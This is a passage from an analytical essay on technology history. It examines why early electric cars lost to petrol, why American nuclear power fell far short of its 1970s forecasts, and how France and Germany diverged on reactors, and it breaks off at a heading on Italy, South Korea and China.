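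Taalbi and Nielsen found that electric cars cost about the same as petrol cars of similar performance, contrary to the usual account. Electric cars cost more on average, but mostly because they were high-end models. The two also found no large gap in range. In *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, an article for Scientific American, they put the average range of an electric car in the 1910s at about 90 miles, and Anthropocene's *Q: Why did gasoline cars come to dominate the road?* (2021) reports that electric and petrol ranges were similar and grew at similar rates from the mid-1890s to the mid-1910s. Electric car makers did differ in location, tending to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. They also did best in cities with many paved roads, because cars with heavy batteries ran badly on rural tracks.

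Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated what car makers would have chosen if the United States had already had its 1917 or 1922 electricity supply in 1902, keeping the estimated relationships the same. In the simulation, the balance tipped towards electric cars, especially in large cities. Gerben Bakker (2021) wrote in a commentary on the study, *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, that electric cars might have reached a share of 68% to 79% if the grid had come twenty years earlier. Taalbi and Nielsen consider a more modest outcome most plausible, with electric cars serving the cities and petrol cars the countryside and touring. They believe the industry had locked itself into petrol by the 1910s, so electricity spread too late to change the outcome.

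The finding about range is less favourable to the electric car than it looks. Rhodes gives a range of 40 to 60 miles on good flat roads, well below 90. Even a 90-mile range would not have made the two kinds of car equivalent, because a petrol car could be refuelled in minutes and an electric car took hours to recharge. Equal prices for equal performance would also have meant little to a buyer who could only afford a Model T, and the purchase price did not include replacement batteries.

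Access to electricity may not be the only reason electric car makers settled where they did. Cities that got electricity early were also rich and had many electrical engineers, and many were flat. Electric cars climbed hills poorly, which Foreman-Peck thinks is why their makers settled in places such as Cleveland and Chicago. Taalbi and Nielsen took roads and other local conditions into account, but some of the apparent effect of the grid may still be due to other features of the cities that had one.

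Chicago comes close to the experiment that Taalbi and Nielsen could only simulate. By 1910 its operating costs per unit of electricity were less than half of London's, and it had more electric passenger cars than any other American city, as their argument would predict. Petrol cars still took over there. Taalbi and Nielsen could reply that Chicago's buyers in the 1910s were choosing from what a national industry offered, and that the industry had chosen petrol a decade earlier. That is a fair reply, but it means that cheap power in one city could not save the electric car even there.

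Electric trucks give a more direct test, because power companies tried to remove the obstacles to their adoption. In 1910 they joined with manufacturers to found the Electric Vehicle Association of America, and they built charging stations and advertised heavily. Breweries, department stores and laundries with large fleets bought electric trucks, and the national total reached about 12,000, but small firms did not follow. Mom concludes that the limited reach of the grid mattered less than these firms' reluctance to pay for a charging station and trained staff. They could instead buy a single petrol truck that needed neither, although it was demonstrably less reliable. Drivers often preferred petrol trucks too, because they cared about top speed, even though electric trucks had the higher average speed in city traffic. The First World War then brought huge orders for petrol trucks from Britain,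 France and finally the United States.

Taalbi and Nielsen could bring the grid forward fifteen or twenty years by changing their data, but in reality somebody would have had to pay for it and build it. Private companies were slow to wire homes because homes were unprofitable, and the large steam turbines that helped to make Chicago's power cheap entered service there only in 1903. To have the power supply of 1917 in 1902, America would have needed better generators or large public subsidies, and probably both. Its economy would have been too different for this to count as one of Mokyr's minimal rewrites. A smaller change that would qualify is for power companies to have started building charging stations in 1900, when they had most to gain from customers who charged at night, rather than in 1910. Given what happened to the trucks, this would probably have produced more electric cabs, vans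 and town cars, and kept them on the road for longer, but it seems unlikely to have given electric cars two-thirds of the market.

This fits Dafoe's doubts about claims that a losing technology could have won, and Arthur's model also supports those doubts. In the city, the gap in quality between electric and gasoline cars was small enough for extra users to close, but the gap was large for a buyer who wanted one car for everything.

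### Four countries, one winner

Foreman-Peck instead asked whether the same type of engine prevailed in separate markets. His figures show how many makers entered the industry in four countries between 1895 and 1904, by engine type.

| Country | Internal combustion | Steam | Electric | Electric share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 426 | 133 | 71 | 11% |
| Britain | 294 | 20 | 20 | 6% |
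| France | 292 | 9 | 21 | 7% |
| Germany | 80 | 2 | 12 | 13% |

The share of car makers building electric cars was highest where electricity was cheap and plentiful. London used only a fifth as much power per head as Berlin in 1905, and the share was twice as high in Germany as in Britain. This supports Taalbi and Nielsen's view that the grid affected what makers built. But the effect seems to have been limited, since only about one maker in eight built electric cars even in Germany.

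Foreman-Peck's argument against chance uses steam as its example. If engineers in the four countries had worked independently, and steam had had an even chance of winning in each, all four countries would have rejected it only (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time. The same calculation could be applied to electric cars, but an even chance is generous when there are three contenders. If each type had a one-in-three chance in each country, all four would have rejected the electric car (2/3)⁴, or about 20% of the time, which would not be very surprising. The fact that all four chose the same winner is stronger evidence against chance, because four independent choices among three equal contenders would agree only 3 × (1/3)⁴, or about 4% of the time.

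These odds hold only if the markets were independent, and the markets were not. Engineers read foreign journals and bought foreign cars. European makes made up half the petrol cars in an American trial of 1902, the successful American Pierce Arrow copied a European design, and in 1905 Ford took apart a component from a crashed French car to learn why it was so light. American steamers also sold in Britain. If Europe counts as one market and the United States as another, the two would agree by chance one time in three. Foreman-Peck himself calls the outcomes only "virtually" independent.

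The Americans were copying what worked, so their copying does not make the result an accident. The average speed of finishers in French road races rose from about 12 miles an hour in 1895 to about 31 in March 1900, by which time nearly all of them drove petrol cars. The Americans also had good reason to keep using steam, since they had cheap fuel and water, and the Locomobile steamer outsold every petrol car of its day. The steamer's lead did not last, which suggests that an early lead was not enough to win in this industry.

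According to a 1902 estimate, at least nine in ten cars on British roads already had internal combustion engines, six years before the Model T appeared. Mass production therefore cannot explain why petrol won in Europe, though it later widened petrol's lead. Cheap fuel cannot explain it either, because petrol cost perhaps twice as much in Europe as in the United States. One kind of increasing return did favour petrol from the start. Shops across America already sold kerosene and petrol in 1900, so touring drivers could buy fuel in places without electricity. But this network existed because people needed lamp oil, and small changes to the early car market would not have removed it.

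### Why the return took so long

Nearly every American home had electricity by the 1950s, so the infrastructure in Taalbi and Nielsen's simulation was fully in place, but electric cars did not come back. Enthusiasts predicted their return from the mid-1960s onwards, and in 1990 California's regulators ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of their sales emission-free by 1998. According to The Henry Ford's *Electrics and Hybrids*, General Motors built 1,117 EV1s, at first with lead-acid batteries, and leased them to volunteers between 1996 and 1999. It then scrapped most of them because it considered the programme too expensive to continue. California had already weakened its rule under pressure from the industry.

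The change was in the battery. Sony sold the first lithium-ion cells in 1991, for portable electronics. By the late 2010s they cost about 97% less per unit of energy stored, and they held several times as much energy per kilogram as lead-acid batteries. Tesla, founded in 2003, built its cars around them. Few people foresaw how much this would matter. Down To Earth's *Distant dream*, a review of Kirsch's book, reports his view that the electric car's future lay in better transport systems rather than better batteries. In 2014 a retired Toyota manager, Bill Reinert, predicted that the market for electric cars would stay small.

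By then governments were paying for the early stages. China subsidised electric cars from about 2009 and later set quotas for manufacturers. The European Union limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars, and when tighter limits took effect in 2020, the plug-in share of new cars rose from about 3% to over 10% in a year. According to the International Energy Agency, electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up 18% of new car sales worldwide in 2023 and more than 20% in 2024, and the agency expected more than a quarter in 2025. In 2024 they made up almost half of new car sales in China and about a tenth in the United States.

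The same batteries were on sale in both countries, so the difference in pace is largely political and commercial. Politics matters within countries too. Davis, Li and Springel (2026), in *Political Ideology and U.S. Electric Vehicle Adoption*, found that about half of new American electric car registrations from 2012 to 2023 were in the 10% of counties that voted most heavily Democratic. The first charging stations also had a lasting effect on sales, and later ones had less, according to MIT CEEPR's *Technology adoption and early network infrastructure provision*. So Taalbi and Nielsen's mechanism is real, at least when the electric car is nearly as good as its rival.

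Electric cars did not sell in large numbers until sixty years after electricity became universal, which suggests that the grid was not the main obstacle in 1900. Their quick return once lithium-ion cells became cheap suggests that the battery mattered more. Lock-in probably explains part of the delay. By 1990 petrol cars had been refined for a century and had filling stations everywhere, and electric cars needed subsidies to catch up. Governments also had reasons to subsidise them that nobody had in 1900, first city smog and then climate change.

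A large market for electric town cars after 1910 might have paid for battery research and brought something like the lithium-ion cell decades sooner, but battery makers had plenty of other customers. Navies needed batteries for submarines, telephone exchanges needed them for backup power, and after the electric starter almost every petrol car carried one. Despite this demand, the standard rechargeable vehicle battery in 1990 was still lead-acid.

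## Why did American nuclear power fall so far short of its forecasts?

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that American reactors would have a capacity of 825 to 1,500 gigawatts by 2000. One gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor, and all American power stations together had a capacity of about 400 gigawatts in 1972. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, by Gielecki and Hewlett, compares the forecast with actual nuclear capacity in 1994, which was 99 gigawatts. Nuclear capacity in 2000 was 98 gigawatts.

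Unlike the electric car, the nuclear reactor never disappeared, and reactors have supplied about a fifth of American electricity since around 1990. The puzzle is why utilities stopped ordering new ones.

### What did the forecasters expect?

The most famous forecast is a poor guide to what the industry believed. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), rejects the argument by the industry's defenders that Strauss meant fusion, then a secret research programme, and not the fission that powers today's reactors. Wellock found nothing about fusion in the staff's suggestions for the speech, and days later Strauss told reporters who asked about fission that such power might be "close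 at hand". When Strauss revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

But Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, and the power companies disowned the phrase. The president of a Cleveland utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Reactors save on fuel but cost a great deal to build, so their prospects depended on construction costs.

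The Atomic Energy Commission's *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), a report to President Kennedy, was more careful. It projected 5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1970 and 40 by 1980. Utilities had 5 gigawatts at the end of 1970 and reached 40 at the end of 1976, four years early. The report's longer-term estimate, that reactors could produce two-thirds of the country's electricity by 2000, was too high, though the report called it optimistic.

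Later forecasts for 2000 rose far too high and then fell quickly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded the commission's 1974 forecast and the lower one its successor agency issued a year later. GAO (1979), a report by Congress's auditing office, gives the government's forecast from just before the accident at Three Mile Island.

| Forecast made in | Nuclear capacity expected in 2000 |
|---|---|
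| 1972 | 825 to 1,500 GW |
| 1974 (low case) | 850 GW |
| 1975 (low case) | 625 GW |
| Early 1979 | 340 GW |
| Actual | 98 GW |

### From subsidised plants to an ordering boom

According to an NRC history, government leaders in the early 1950s hurried to develop civilian nuclear power because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States. Nobody thought the country would soon run short of electricity. This rivalry resembles the competition that Dafoe thinks drives the adoption of technology, except that the countries wanted prestige and influence more than cheaper electricity.

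*United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes how the government developed civilian nuclear power. The first full-scale plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, reached full power in December 1957. It produced only 60 megawatts, and its planners knew it could not compete on cost. Its light-water reactor had started as a design for an aircraft carrier. The Navy had already paid to develop such reactors for submarines, which gave them a long lead over the many other types that the Atomic Energy Commission tried. That lead is the basis for Cowan's suggestion that a different reactor might have done better with equal investment.

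The commission then helped utilities build small demonstration plants by paying for research and lending them fuel. Two larger plants followed in 1962 and 1963, at about $180 per kilowatt after the subsidy, compared with $110 to $160 for coal plants. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt with no subsidy. The industry called this a turnkey contract because the buyer had only to turn the key. In *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, Montgomery and Quirk (1978) count 13 such plants, which General Electric and its rival Westinghouse sold between December 1962 and mid-1966.

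The manufacturers lost heavily on the 13 plants. According to a government estimate that Montgomery and Quirk reproduce, the plants cost about $2.3 billion to build, and the utilities paid about $1.25 billion.

By one account, General Electric expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but to break even by the third plant, as costs fell with experience. If so, the contracts fit Liebowitz and Margolis's description of an owner subsidizing early buyers to get a technology started. Montgomery and Quirk doubt that the companies knowingly sold at such a loss. Most of the causes that Westinghouse later gave for its overruns, such as wages rising by 30% a year, appeared only after 1966, and the manufacturers had no special way to foresee them. Montgomery and Quirk think the companies were mainly trying to prove that large reactors worked.

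Whatever the motive for the turnkey offers, they worked as advertising. Utilities ordered 21 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, and Resources reported that nuclear plants made up more than half of the steam-powered capacity that utilities planned in 1966. General Electric stopped offering fixed prices in June 1966, so most of these buyers carried the risk of overruns themselves, but they still based their estimates on the turnkey prices. They were also ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when the largest one running produced 255. Utilities expected the reactors they ordered in 1967 to cost about $150 per kilowatt, but those finished by the start of 1977 had cost an average of $365. For 1968 orders, the figures were $155 and $460.

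### When did the orders stop?

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. Montgomery and Quirk had published these figures a year before the accident, though popular accounts often date the end of American nuclear construction from that day.

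| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 5 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 |

Reactor orders collapsed four years before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so the accident cannot have caused the collapse. Utilities placed their last order of that era in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

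The timing points instead to electricity demand. Demand had grown by about 7% a year for decades, doubling every ten years. Growth then slowed sharply after the oil embargo of October 1973, as energy prices rose and the economy went into recession. Utilities no longer needed all the plants they had planned, and reactors were the obvious ones to put off because they took the longest and cost the most to build. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine by the end of September 1974. Some utilities could not raise the money, including one in Georgia that postponed two reactors in 1973 after the state refused to let it raise its rates.

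Slower growth in electricity use also accounts for much of the error in the forecasts. At 7% a year, use would have grown about sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. A forecaster who assumed 7% growth and got nuclear power's share exactly right would still have overestimated its capacity about threefold. The 1972 forecast was eight to fifteen times too high, so reactors must also have won only a third to a fifth of the market share the commission expected.

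Demand alone cannot explain that smaller share. Utilities also cancelled and delayed coal plants, as Holl and colleagues note, but coal's share of American electricity rose from under half in 1973 to about 57% in 1988. Several utilities had already switched planned plants from nuclear to coal in 1972, before the embargo, because reactors were becoming too expensive and taking too long to build.

### Why did reactors become more expensive?

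The energy analyst Charles Komanoff made the standard comparison with coal in 1981. He collected the costs of 46 reactors completed between the end of 1971 and 1978, and of 116 coal plants from about the same years. After inflation, the cost per kilowatt of capacity rose by 142% for reactors and 68% for coal plants, even though the coal plants had added expensive pollution controls. Reactors cost 6% more than coal plants at the start of the period and 52% more at the end.

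Because uranium was cheaper than coal, a reactor could cost 20% to 40% more to build than a coal plant and still produce electricity at the same price. By this measure, nuclear power was clearly cheaper than coal power in 1971 but more expensive in 1978.

Multinational Monitor (1986) reports that a Harvard and MIT team under Irvin Bupp found in 1974 and 1975 that reactor costs were rising two to three times as fast as those of coal plants. The industry disputed this, and in The Christian Science Monitor's *King Coal* (May 1981), a spokesman for the nuclear companies predicted that construction costs would level off and argued that Komanoff had underestimated the cost of coal. Costs kept rising, and the 75 reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977 and later completed had overnight costs, which exclude interest, averaging about three times the original estimates.

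General inflation explains part of the increase in reactor costs. Montgomery and Quirk calculated that reactors would have become about 60% more expensive between 1972 and 1976 if their costs had followed construction prices and interest rates, but they became 136% more expensive. The rest must come from something particular to reactors, and the candidates are safety rules, organised opposition and the way the industry built its plants.

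#### Rules that changed during construction

Regulators often changed the requirements for reactors that were already under construction. If a new rule requires stronger pipe supports after the walls are up, engineers must redraw the plans and crews must take out finished work while other crews wait. In 1971, tests suggested that the emergency cooling systems meant to flood an overheating core might not work as designed. The commission tightened its standards, which added about $4 million to the cost of a typical reactor. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that disabled safety systems, and the NRC wrote new fire rules. Some of the changes therefore addressed real defects in designs that the industry had scaled up before it had experience running them.

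The commission estimated in 1974 that safety and environmental changes from 1971 to 1973 had added about $90 per kilowatt to the cost of a plant ordered in 1973. Utilities then expected such a plant to cost about $580 per kilowatt, so the changes made up about 15% of the cost. This estimate was for a hypothetical plant. But on Komanoff's figures, reactors finished in 1978 would have needed to be between 8% and 21% cheaper to match coal, so three years of new rules could have been enough to make nuclear power more expensive than coal.

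#### Calvert Cliffs and the opponents

Opponents of nuclear power won their most important legal victory in a case about a plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission must weigh all of a reactor's environmental effects, such as the warm water it discharges, as well as the danger from radiation. The commission chose not to appeal and rewrote its procedures for every plant that was not yet running. By October 1972 the ruling had delayed an estimated 48 plants.

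Utilities still ordered 108 reactors in the three years after the ruling, so it did not put buyers off, but it did affect time and cost. Bupp's team found that reactors with long licensing periods cost more, and concluded that opponents had used licensing hearings to make utilities pay for what they saw as the social costs of nuclear power. Linda Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and also found that public participation had a major effect on costs. She blamed the regulators' inability to settle certain recurring issues.

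Licensing also slowed for applications that nobody contested. Montgomery and Quirk compared applications from 1966 with those from 1970. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 14 to 41 months for contested applications and from 9 to 28 months for uncontested ones. Most of the extra delay therefore had a cause other than opposition to individual applications, probably a small staff handling a large number of them. Only three of the 1970 applications were uncontested, however, and opponents could slow every application by winning a general rule change. Montgomery and Quirk conclude that shortages of staff, labour and equipment drove costs before 1970, and that the changes opponents had won in the licensing process mattered more afterwards.

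Local politics may also have played a part. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that places with stronger environmental attitudes and policies had more expensive nuclear plants but not more expensive coal plants. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, since nobody has measured local opposition directly. The wider public was not yet hostile in 1976, when Californians voted two to one against a proposal to halt nuclear construction.

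#### Plants that were hard to build

Reactor construction was going badly before the rules changed much. A trade survey in March 1970 found delays caused by labour trouble at 28 plants, licensing at 25, late delivery of the steel reactor vessel at 21 and public opposition at 16.

Utilities bought their reactors from one of four manufacturers, but most hired their own engineers to design much of the rest of the plant, so lessons from one site were of limited use at the next. Costs varied widely even though all the plants had the same national regulator. Reactors that started up in 1976 cost between $415 and $692 per kilowatt. At Diablo Canyon in California, engineers discovered in 1981 that builders had installed some of the earthquake supports using drawings for the wrong unit, whose layout was a mirror image.

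Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) at MIT conducted the most detailed study of the whole record. They compared the overnight costs of 107 American reactors and used government estimates, which split a plant's cost into 61 categories, to see which parts had become more expensive. Later reactors of a given design cost more than the first one, so the learning rate was negative. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware.

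Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied the containment building, the thick shell meant to hold in radiation after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of the increase. At recent plants, workers' productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

Soft costs and regulation are hard to separate, though, so the MIT results show where the money went more clearly than who was responsible. Time a crew spends idle while inspectors check a weld counts as low productivity in these accounts, even if a rule caused the wait.

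### How do delay and interest multiply the cost?

A utility borrows to build a reactor and earns nothing from it until it runs. If it spends the overnight cost C evenly over T years and pays interest at a rate r, the total it owes on the day the plant opens is

total = C × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT).

A plant with an overnight cost of $2 billion costs $2.3 billion if it is built in five years at 5% interest. The cost rises to $2.7 billion if construction takes twelve years at the same rate, or five years at 12%. If it takes twelve years at 12%, the cost is $4.5 billion. Slow construction and high interest rates together raise the cost far more than either does alone, and American utilities faced both around 1980.

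A delay also costs more the later it comes. If the finished plant in the last case sits idle for two years while its owner waits for a licence, interest adds another $1.2 billion. A two-year wait for a construction permit adds little interest, because the owner has spent little by then. So interest probably doesn't explain why Bupp's team found that plants with longer waits for a permit cost more. They suggested that long reviews reflected regulators' demands for bigger design changes.

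Inflation makes these totals look worse than they were. If 8 percentage points of a 12% interest rate only made up for inflation, the twelve-year plant would cost about $2.6 billion in constant dollars. Interest cannot explain the rise in overnight costs, which exclude it.

### Was regulation decisive?

Jack Devanney, an engineer who became a reactor developer, argues in a 2020 book that regulation was to blame. The writer Jason Crawford brought the argument to a wider audience in a review. Regulators assume that every dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, so no dose is entirely safe. They then require plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Devanney objects that what counts as reasonable depends on what the industry can afford. Whenever reactors become cheaper than coal, regulators can ask for more precautions until the price advantage is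 gone. They also have little reason to hold back, since they are blamed for accidents but get no credit for cheap electricity.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) adopts much of this account. It reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. It also gives Devanney's estimate that nuclear electricity could cost $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour under better rules, compared with $50 for coal.

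The ninefold increase exaggerates the problem, because many of the 1960s reactors were turnkey plants whose buyers paid little more than half the construction cost. Coal plants also became 68% more expensive, though no radiation rules applied to them. Nuclear costs were already running well over estimates in the late 1960s, when, according to Montgomery and Quirk, opponents and new safety rules played only a minor part.

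Devanney and Crawford's argument is stronger for the 1970s. New rules were probably the main reason reactor costs rose faster than coal plant costs, and without those rules nuclear power could have kept a larger share of the plants that utilities later built. But a utility that did not need new power stations would not have ordered one in 1975, whatever the rules were.

### What did Three Mile Island change?

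The Three Mile Island accident mattered most for reactors that utilities had already begun. The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980 and then required changes to equipment, operator training and emergency plans. GAO had estimated that capacity would reach 152 gigawatts if utilities finished every plant that had a construction permit and the government issued no more. Actual capacity levelled off at about 100 gigawatts. Utilities completed more than forty reactors after the accident, but they abandoned roughly 50 gigawatts that already had permits. Weak demand and interest rates well above 10% also contributed to the cancellations, so the accident's share of that loss is uncertain.

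The Three Mile Island accident clearly affected the Shoreham plant on Long Island. NRRI (1980), a research institute for utility regulators, already expected the plant to cost at least five times its first estimate. Rules introduced after the accident required a workable evacuation plan, and in 1983 the county government declared that no such plan was possible and refused to take part in one. The utility finished the reactor for more than $5 billion but agreed in 1989 to close it before it had sold any power commercially. Without the accident, the county would have had no such veto, so Shoreham is a clear case of contingency, but it accounts for less than a gigawatt of the shortfall.

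### Vogtle and the present revival

Congress tried to remove the causes of the old delays. A 1992 law let the NRC approve a standard design in advance and issue a single licence to build and operate a plant, so that owners would not finish a reactor and then wait for permission to run it. In 2005 Congress added tax credits and loan guarantees. Companies applied to build more than two dozen reactors, but electricity demand stopped growing and shale gas became cheap. They began building only four, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, all of the same Westinghouse design.

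The Vogtle reactors started commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late. They cost about $35 billion with financing, or nearly $16,000 per kilowatt, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and the owners of V.C. Summer abandoned construction that year after spending about $9 billion.

Regulation caused some of the trouble. In 2009 the NRC required new reactors to withstand the impact of an airliner, and Westinghouse had to redesign the outer shield building. But most of the trouble arose because construction began before engineers had finished the detailed design, factories delivered prefabricated sections late and badly made, and few American workers had built a reactor before. The plant cost two and a half times its estimate even though the new licensing system had removed much of what Devanney and others blame.

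Meanwhile, thirteen reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, many because cheap gas had undercut them. Data centres have since changed the market again. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that they used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Technology companies want power around the clock, and some will pay more than the market price if it is generated without carbon emissions.

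This has made it worthwhile to reopen closed plants. The NRC cleared Palisades in Michigan to return to operating status in August 2025. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of Three Mile Island's other reactor, which restarted in 1985, six years after the accident, and closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Its owner plans to restart it in 2027. Google has a similar agreement for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which is due back in 2029. Together the three would supply a little over 2 gigawatts.

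President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025. They set a goal of 400 gigawatts by 2050, about four times present capacity, with ten large reactors under construction by 2030. They also gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. In line with Devanney's argument, they directed the NRC to reconsider both the assumption that every dose of radiation is harmful and the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule.

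Firm commitments are much smaller than the goal. In October 2025 the government announced a plan with Westinghouse's owners to build at least $80 billion worth of large reactors, but at the end of that year no American company had one under construction. The most advanced projects were for smaller reactors. TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, had begun preparing a site in Wyoming in 2024 for a 345-megawatt reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had applied to build a 300-megawatt light-water reactor at Clinch River, where Congress had cancelled an experimental reactor in 1983. A large reactor begun in late 2026 would be unlikely to produce electricity before the 2030s, so the data centres expected to need it would have to get power elsewhere until then.

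## Why did countries with the same reactors make different choices?

Nuclear reactors supply about two-thirds of France's electricity and none of Germany's. Both countries built light-water reactors derived from American designs, and both were building them fast in the 1970s. Comparing such countries is the closest available substitute for a repeated experiment, but the cases are not independent, because the countries bought from the same few suppliers and reacted to the same accidents.

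### How light water spread

Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but also absorbs some, so a light-water reactor has to run on enriched uranium, which has a higher share of easily split atoms than natural uranium. Graphite and heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, absorb far fewer neutrons, so reactors that use either can run on natural uranium. In the 1950s only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could enrich uranium on a large scale, so other countries had good reason to avoid light-water reactors.

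Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), traces the dominance of light-water reactors to the lead they gained from the US Navy's submarines, the first of which, the Nautilus, put to sea in 1955. American export policy extended this lead abroad. The United States sold allies enriched uranium from plants it had built for its weapons programme. In 1958 it agreed to support American-type power stations in the countries of Euratom, the new European atomic energy body, with cheap loans and fuel guarantees. Only three plants resulted, but they gave European engineers their first experience of light-water reactors. General Electric and Westinghouse licensed their designs to German, French and Japanese manufacturers. Foreign utilities also read about the turnkey prices of the mid-1960s, at which the two companies were selling plants at a loss.

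Britain and France had started with reactors that used natural uranium, graphite and carbon dioxide coolant, partly because these also made plutonium for bombs. President de Gaulle liked the French version because it needed no American fuel. But the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), wanted light-water reactors, against the wishes of the atomic energy agency that had developed the graphite design. De Gaulle's successor, Georges Pompidou, decided in EDF's favour within months of taking office in 1969. Britain persisted with gas cooling and in 1965 chose an improved model, the advanced gas-cooled reactor. The first such station, Dungeness B, did not supply electricity until 1983.

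### Did a better reactor lose?

Cowan says experts considered light water inferior to its rivals. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog essay, goes further and claims that light water blocked reactors that were both safer and more economical. There is good evidence that light water had a head start, but much weaker evidence that any rival was better.

Several rivals to the light-water reactor got a serious trial. Britain built 14 advanced gas-cooled reactors, most of them late and over budget, and then switched to light water for its next station. France built Superphénix, a 1.2-gigawatt reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which cost about 65 billion francs over its life, according to *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012). Canada's heavy-water reactor did best, though its construction costs rose too. It supplies more than half of Ontario's electricity, and Canada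 has exported it to several countries, including South Korea and China.

The Soviet Union had no American licence, but the reactor it exported most was also a light-water design. Both countries' designs grew out of work on submarines, so this shows only that two navies with the same needs chose the same kind of reactor. China has tried Canadian heavy-water reactors and a small gas-cooled reactor of its own, but nearly all its large reactors use light water. It chose late, though, when light water already had the most suppliers and trained engineers.

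None of these rivals received as much development as light water, so Cowan could still be right. However, much of the rise in American costs came from labour, supervision and concrete, which a different reactor core would have needed too. A small change to the past, such as a navy that preferred sodium cooling, might well have led to a different standard reactor, but that reactor probably would not have been cheap.

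### France and West Germany

In March 1974, a few months after the price of oil quadrupled, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that France would order 13 large reactors within two years. Oil, nearly all of it imported, was then the country's largest source of electricity. France had little gas, and its coal was expensive. AI Impacts notes that Messmer announced the plan without public or parliamentary debate.

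In Grubler's account, the French public had almost no say in nuclear power. A small corps of state engineers ran the ministries, EDF and the atomic energy agency, and usually settled disputes among themselves. EDF ordered identical reactors in batches and acted as its own engineer on site. Its head, Marcel Boiteux, said that its control of quality and cost extended "to the beefsteak" in the workers' canteens. French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 in the United States. France built 58 reactors, and 50 of their 66 gigawatts of capacity came into use between 1980 and 1990.

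France had some public opposition to nuclear power, so Grubler exaggerates in writing that it had effectively none. A protester died in a clash with police at the Superphénix site in 1977, and President Mitterrand cancelled a station at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981 after years of local resistance. But French opponents had few opportunities to stop a reactor.

West German opponents of nuclear power had many opportunities to block a reactor. Regional and partly private utilities ordered the reactors, state governments licensed them, and courts could halt construction. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and its owners never built it. West Germany also had its own coal, backed by powerful miners' unions. Its utilities still built enough reactors to supply about a third of the country's electricity in the late 1980s, but according to AI Impacts they began no new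 ones after 1982.

Germany closed its reactors because of national politics. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, elected in 1998, negotiated a gradual closure with the utilities. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and about 250,000 Germans joined protests in the following weeks. Merkel's government took eight reactors offline almost immediately and soon returned to a closing date of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut gas supplies.

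Without the tsunami, the newest German reactors would probably have run into the 2030s, so the timing of the closure was contingent. The tsunami explains less about the long-term decline, since German utilities had stopped building new reactors almost thirty years earlier.

### What the German closures cost

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used an algorithm and hourly records of German power plants to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. They estimated the social cost of the closures at €3 to €8 billion a year, or roughly €40 to €100 for each German resident, mostly from extra deaths caused by air pollution.

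Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste was far smaller than the cost of closing Germany's reactors. They conclude that policymakers would have had to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. Yet more than 81% of German residents supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey cited in an earlier version of the paper.

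The estimate assumes that Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors open. Renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, and some of the political support for that may have depended on the promise to close the reactors. If so, the true cost of closing them was lower than the estimate. The estimate also covers existing reactors, which are cheap to run, so it doesn't show that Germany should have built new ones.

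### Italy, South Korea and China

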